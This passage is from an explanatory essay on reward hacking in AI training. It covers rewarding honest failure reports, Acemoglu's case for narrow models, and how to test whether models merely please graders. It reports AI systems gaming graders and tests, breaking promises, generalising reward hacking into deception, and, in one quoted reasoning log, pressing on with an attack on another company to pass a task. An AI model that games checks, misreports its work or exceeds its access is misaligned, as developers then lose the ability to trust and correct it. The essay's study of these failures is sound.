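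### Letting the model report that it can't do the task

Some tasks are impossible because the instructions contradict one another or a test contains a mistake. If only a pass is rewarded, a model can earn a reward on such a task only by using an exploit. During the attack on Hugging Face, one log of the models' reasoning included the words "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

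The developer can instead reward an honest report of failure. The promise-breaking test suggests this could make a large difference, since the late version of o3 broke its promise in only 9 percent of runs when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But the test changed the model's beliefs about the reward and did not train the model with a different reward.

The reward for honestly reporting failure is difficult to set. Suppose a pass scores 1, a failed attempt scores 0, and an exploit gets past the grader 60 percent of the time. An honest report must then earn more than 0.6 to beat the exploit on average. But at that reward, a model that has written a solution with a 50 percent chance of being right would also score more by withdrawing it and reporting failure. If better auditing cuts the exploit's success rate to 10 percent, a reward of 0.2 is enough, and the model gains by submitting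 any solution with more than a 20 percent chance of being right. The developer can check for false reports of failure by including some tasks known to be solvable.

Letting a model report failure resembles giving a foreman slack, because it removes the pressure to choose between gaming and failing. A foreman can use the spare time to find out why the line fell short, and the line may run better next month, but reporting failure doesn't make a model any more able to do the task. The developer learns something from the report, perhaps that a test is broken, and has to fix it. Giving the model more time might not help either, since it could spend the time looking for exploits.

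People also have reasons to be honest that don't depend on the bonus, as METR's human participants mostly showed. A manager who tells a foreman that it is acceptable to report a shortfall honestly can therefore expect some effect. But AI training reinforces whatever scores highest, so telling a model the same thing has little effect unless the grader also rewards honest reports of failure.

### Simpler measures and narrower models

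In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues that reward gaming begins with the way companies train one large model for many separate purposes, such as coding, legal work and mathematics, and repeatedly retrain the whole model on imperfect measures. Each round may add an ability but distort the rest of the model's behaviour, a result he calls "distorted intelligence". He favours simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined fields. He admits that the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure of this diagnosis.

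Some evidence supports training separate models instead of training one model on everything. Anthropic found that reward hacking on training tasks led to deception elsewhere. OpenAI trained a "nerdy" personality with a reward model that happened to favour mentions of goblins and similar creatures. The company then used the results to train other models, and several became fixated on goblins. Separate models would have confined the mistake to one model. The prediction that varied training favours reward-seeking is another reason to keep models separate.

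Narrow models can game simple measures too. Rogero describes a program trained only to race a boat in a video game, which drove in circles collecting bonus items and never finished the course. Another model, trained only to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, learned to recognise which hospital had taken the scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Much of the recent reward hacking has happened in coding, a well-defined field where the usual measure, whether the tests pass, is very simple.

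The case for broad training is that good habits may spread as bad ones do. OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty and openness to correction, in fields including health, education, law and engineering. On over 80 percent of more than 50 separate tests of good behaviour, this model did better than one that had received the same amount of other training. METR thought that enough training of this kind, in more varied settings, might eliminate attempts to exploit automatic graders.

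High scores on tests of good behaviour are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that has learned to please graders would also do well. OpenAI could test whether its trained model has done so by giving it false beliefs about what its grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did, and checking whether it stays honest.

Acemoglu's proposal seems most useful for limiting the harm from gaming. A model that only drafts contracts and has no tools for reaching other computers can't attack another company to pass a test, though it may still learn to write contracts that merely look sound to its grader. A company can get much of the same protection by restricting what a general model can access, as long as the restrictions hold better than OpenAI's did in July.
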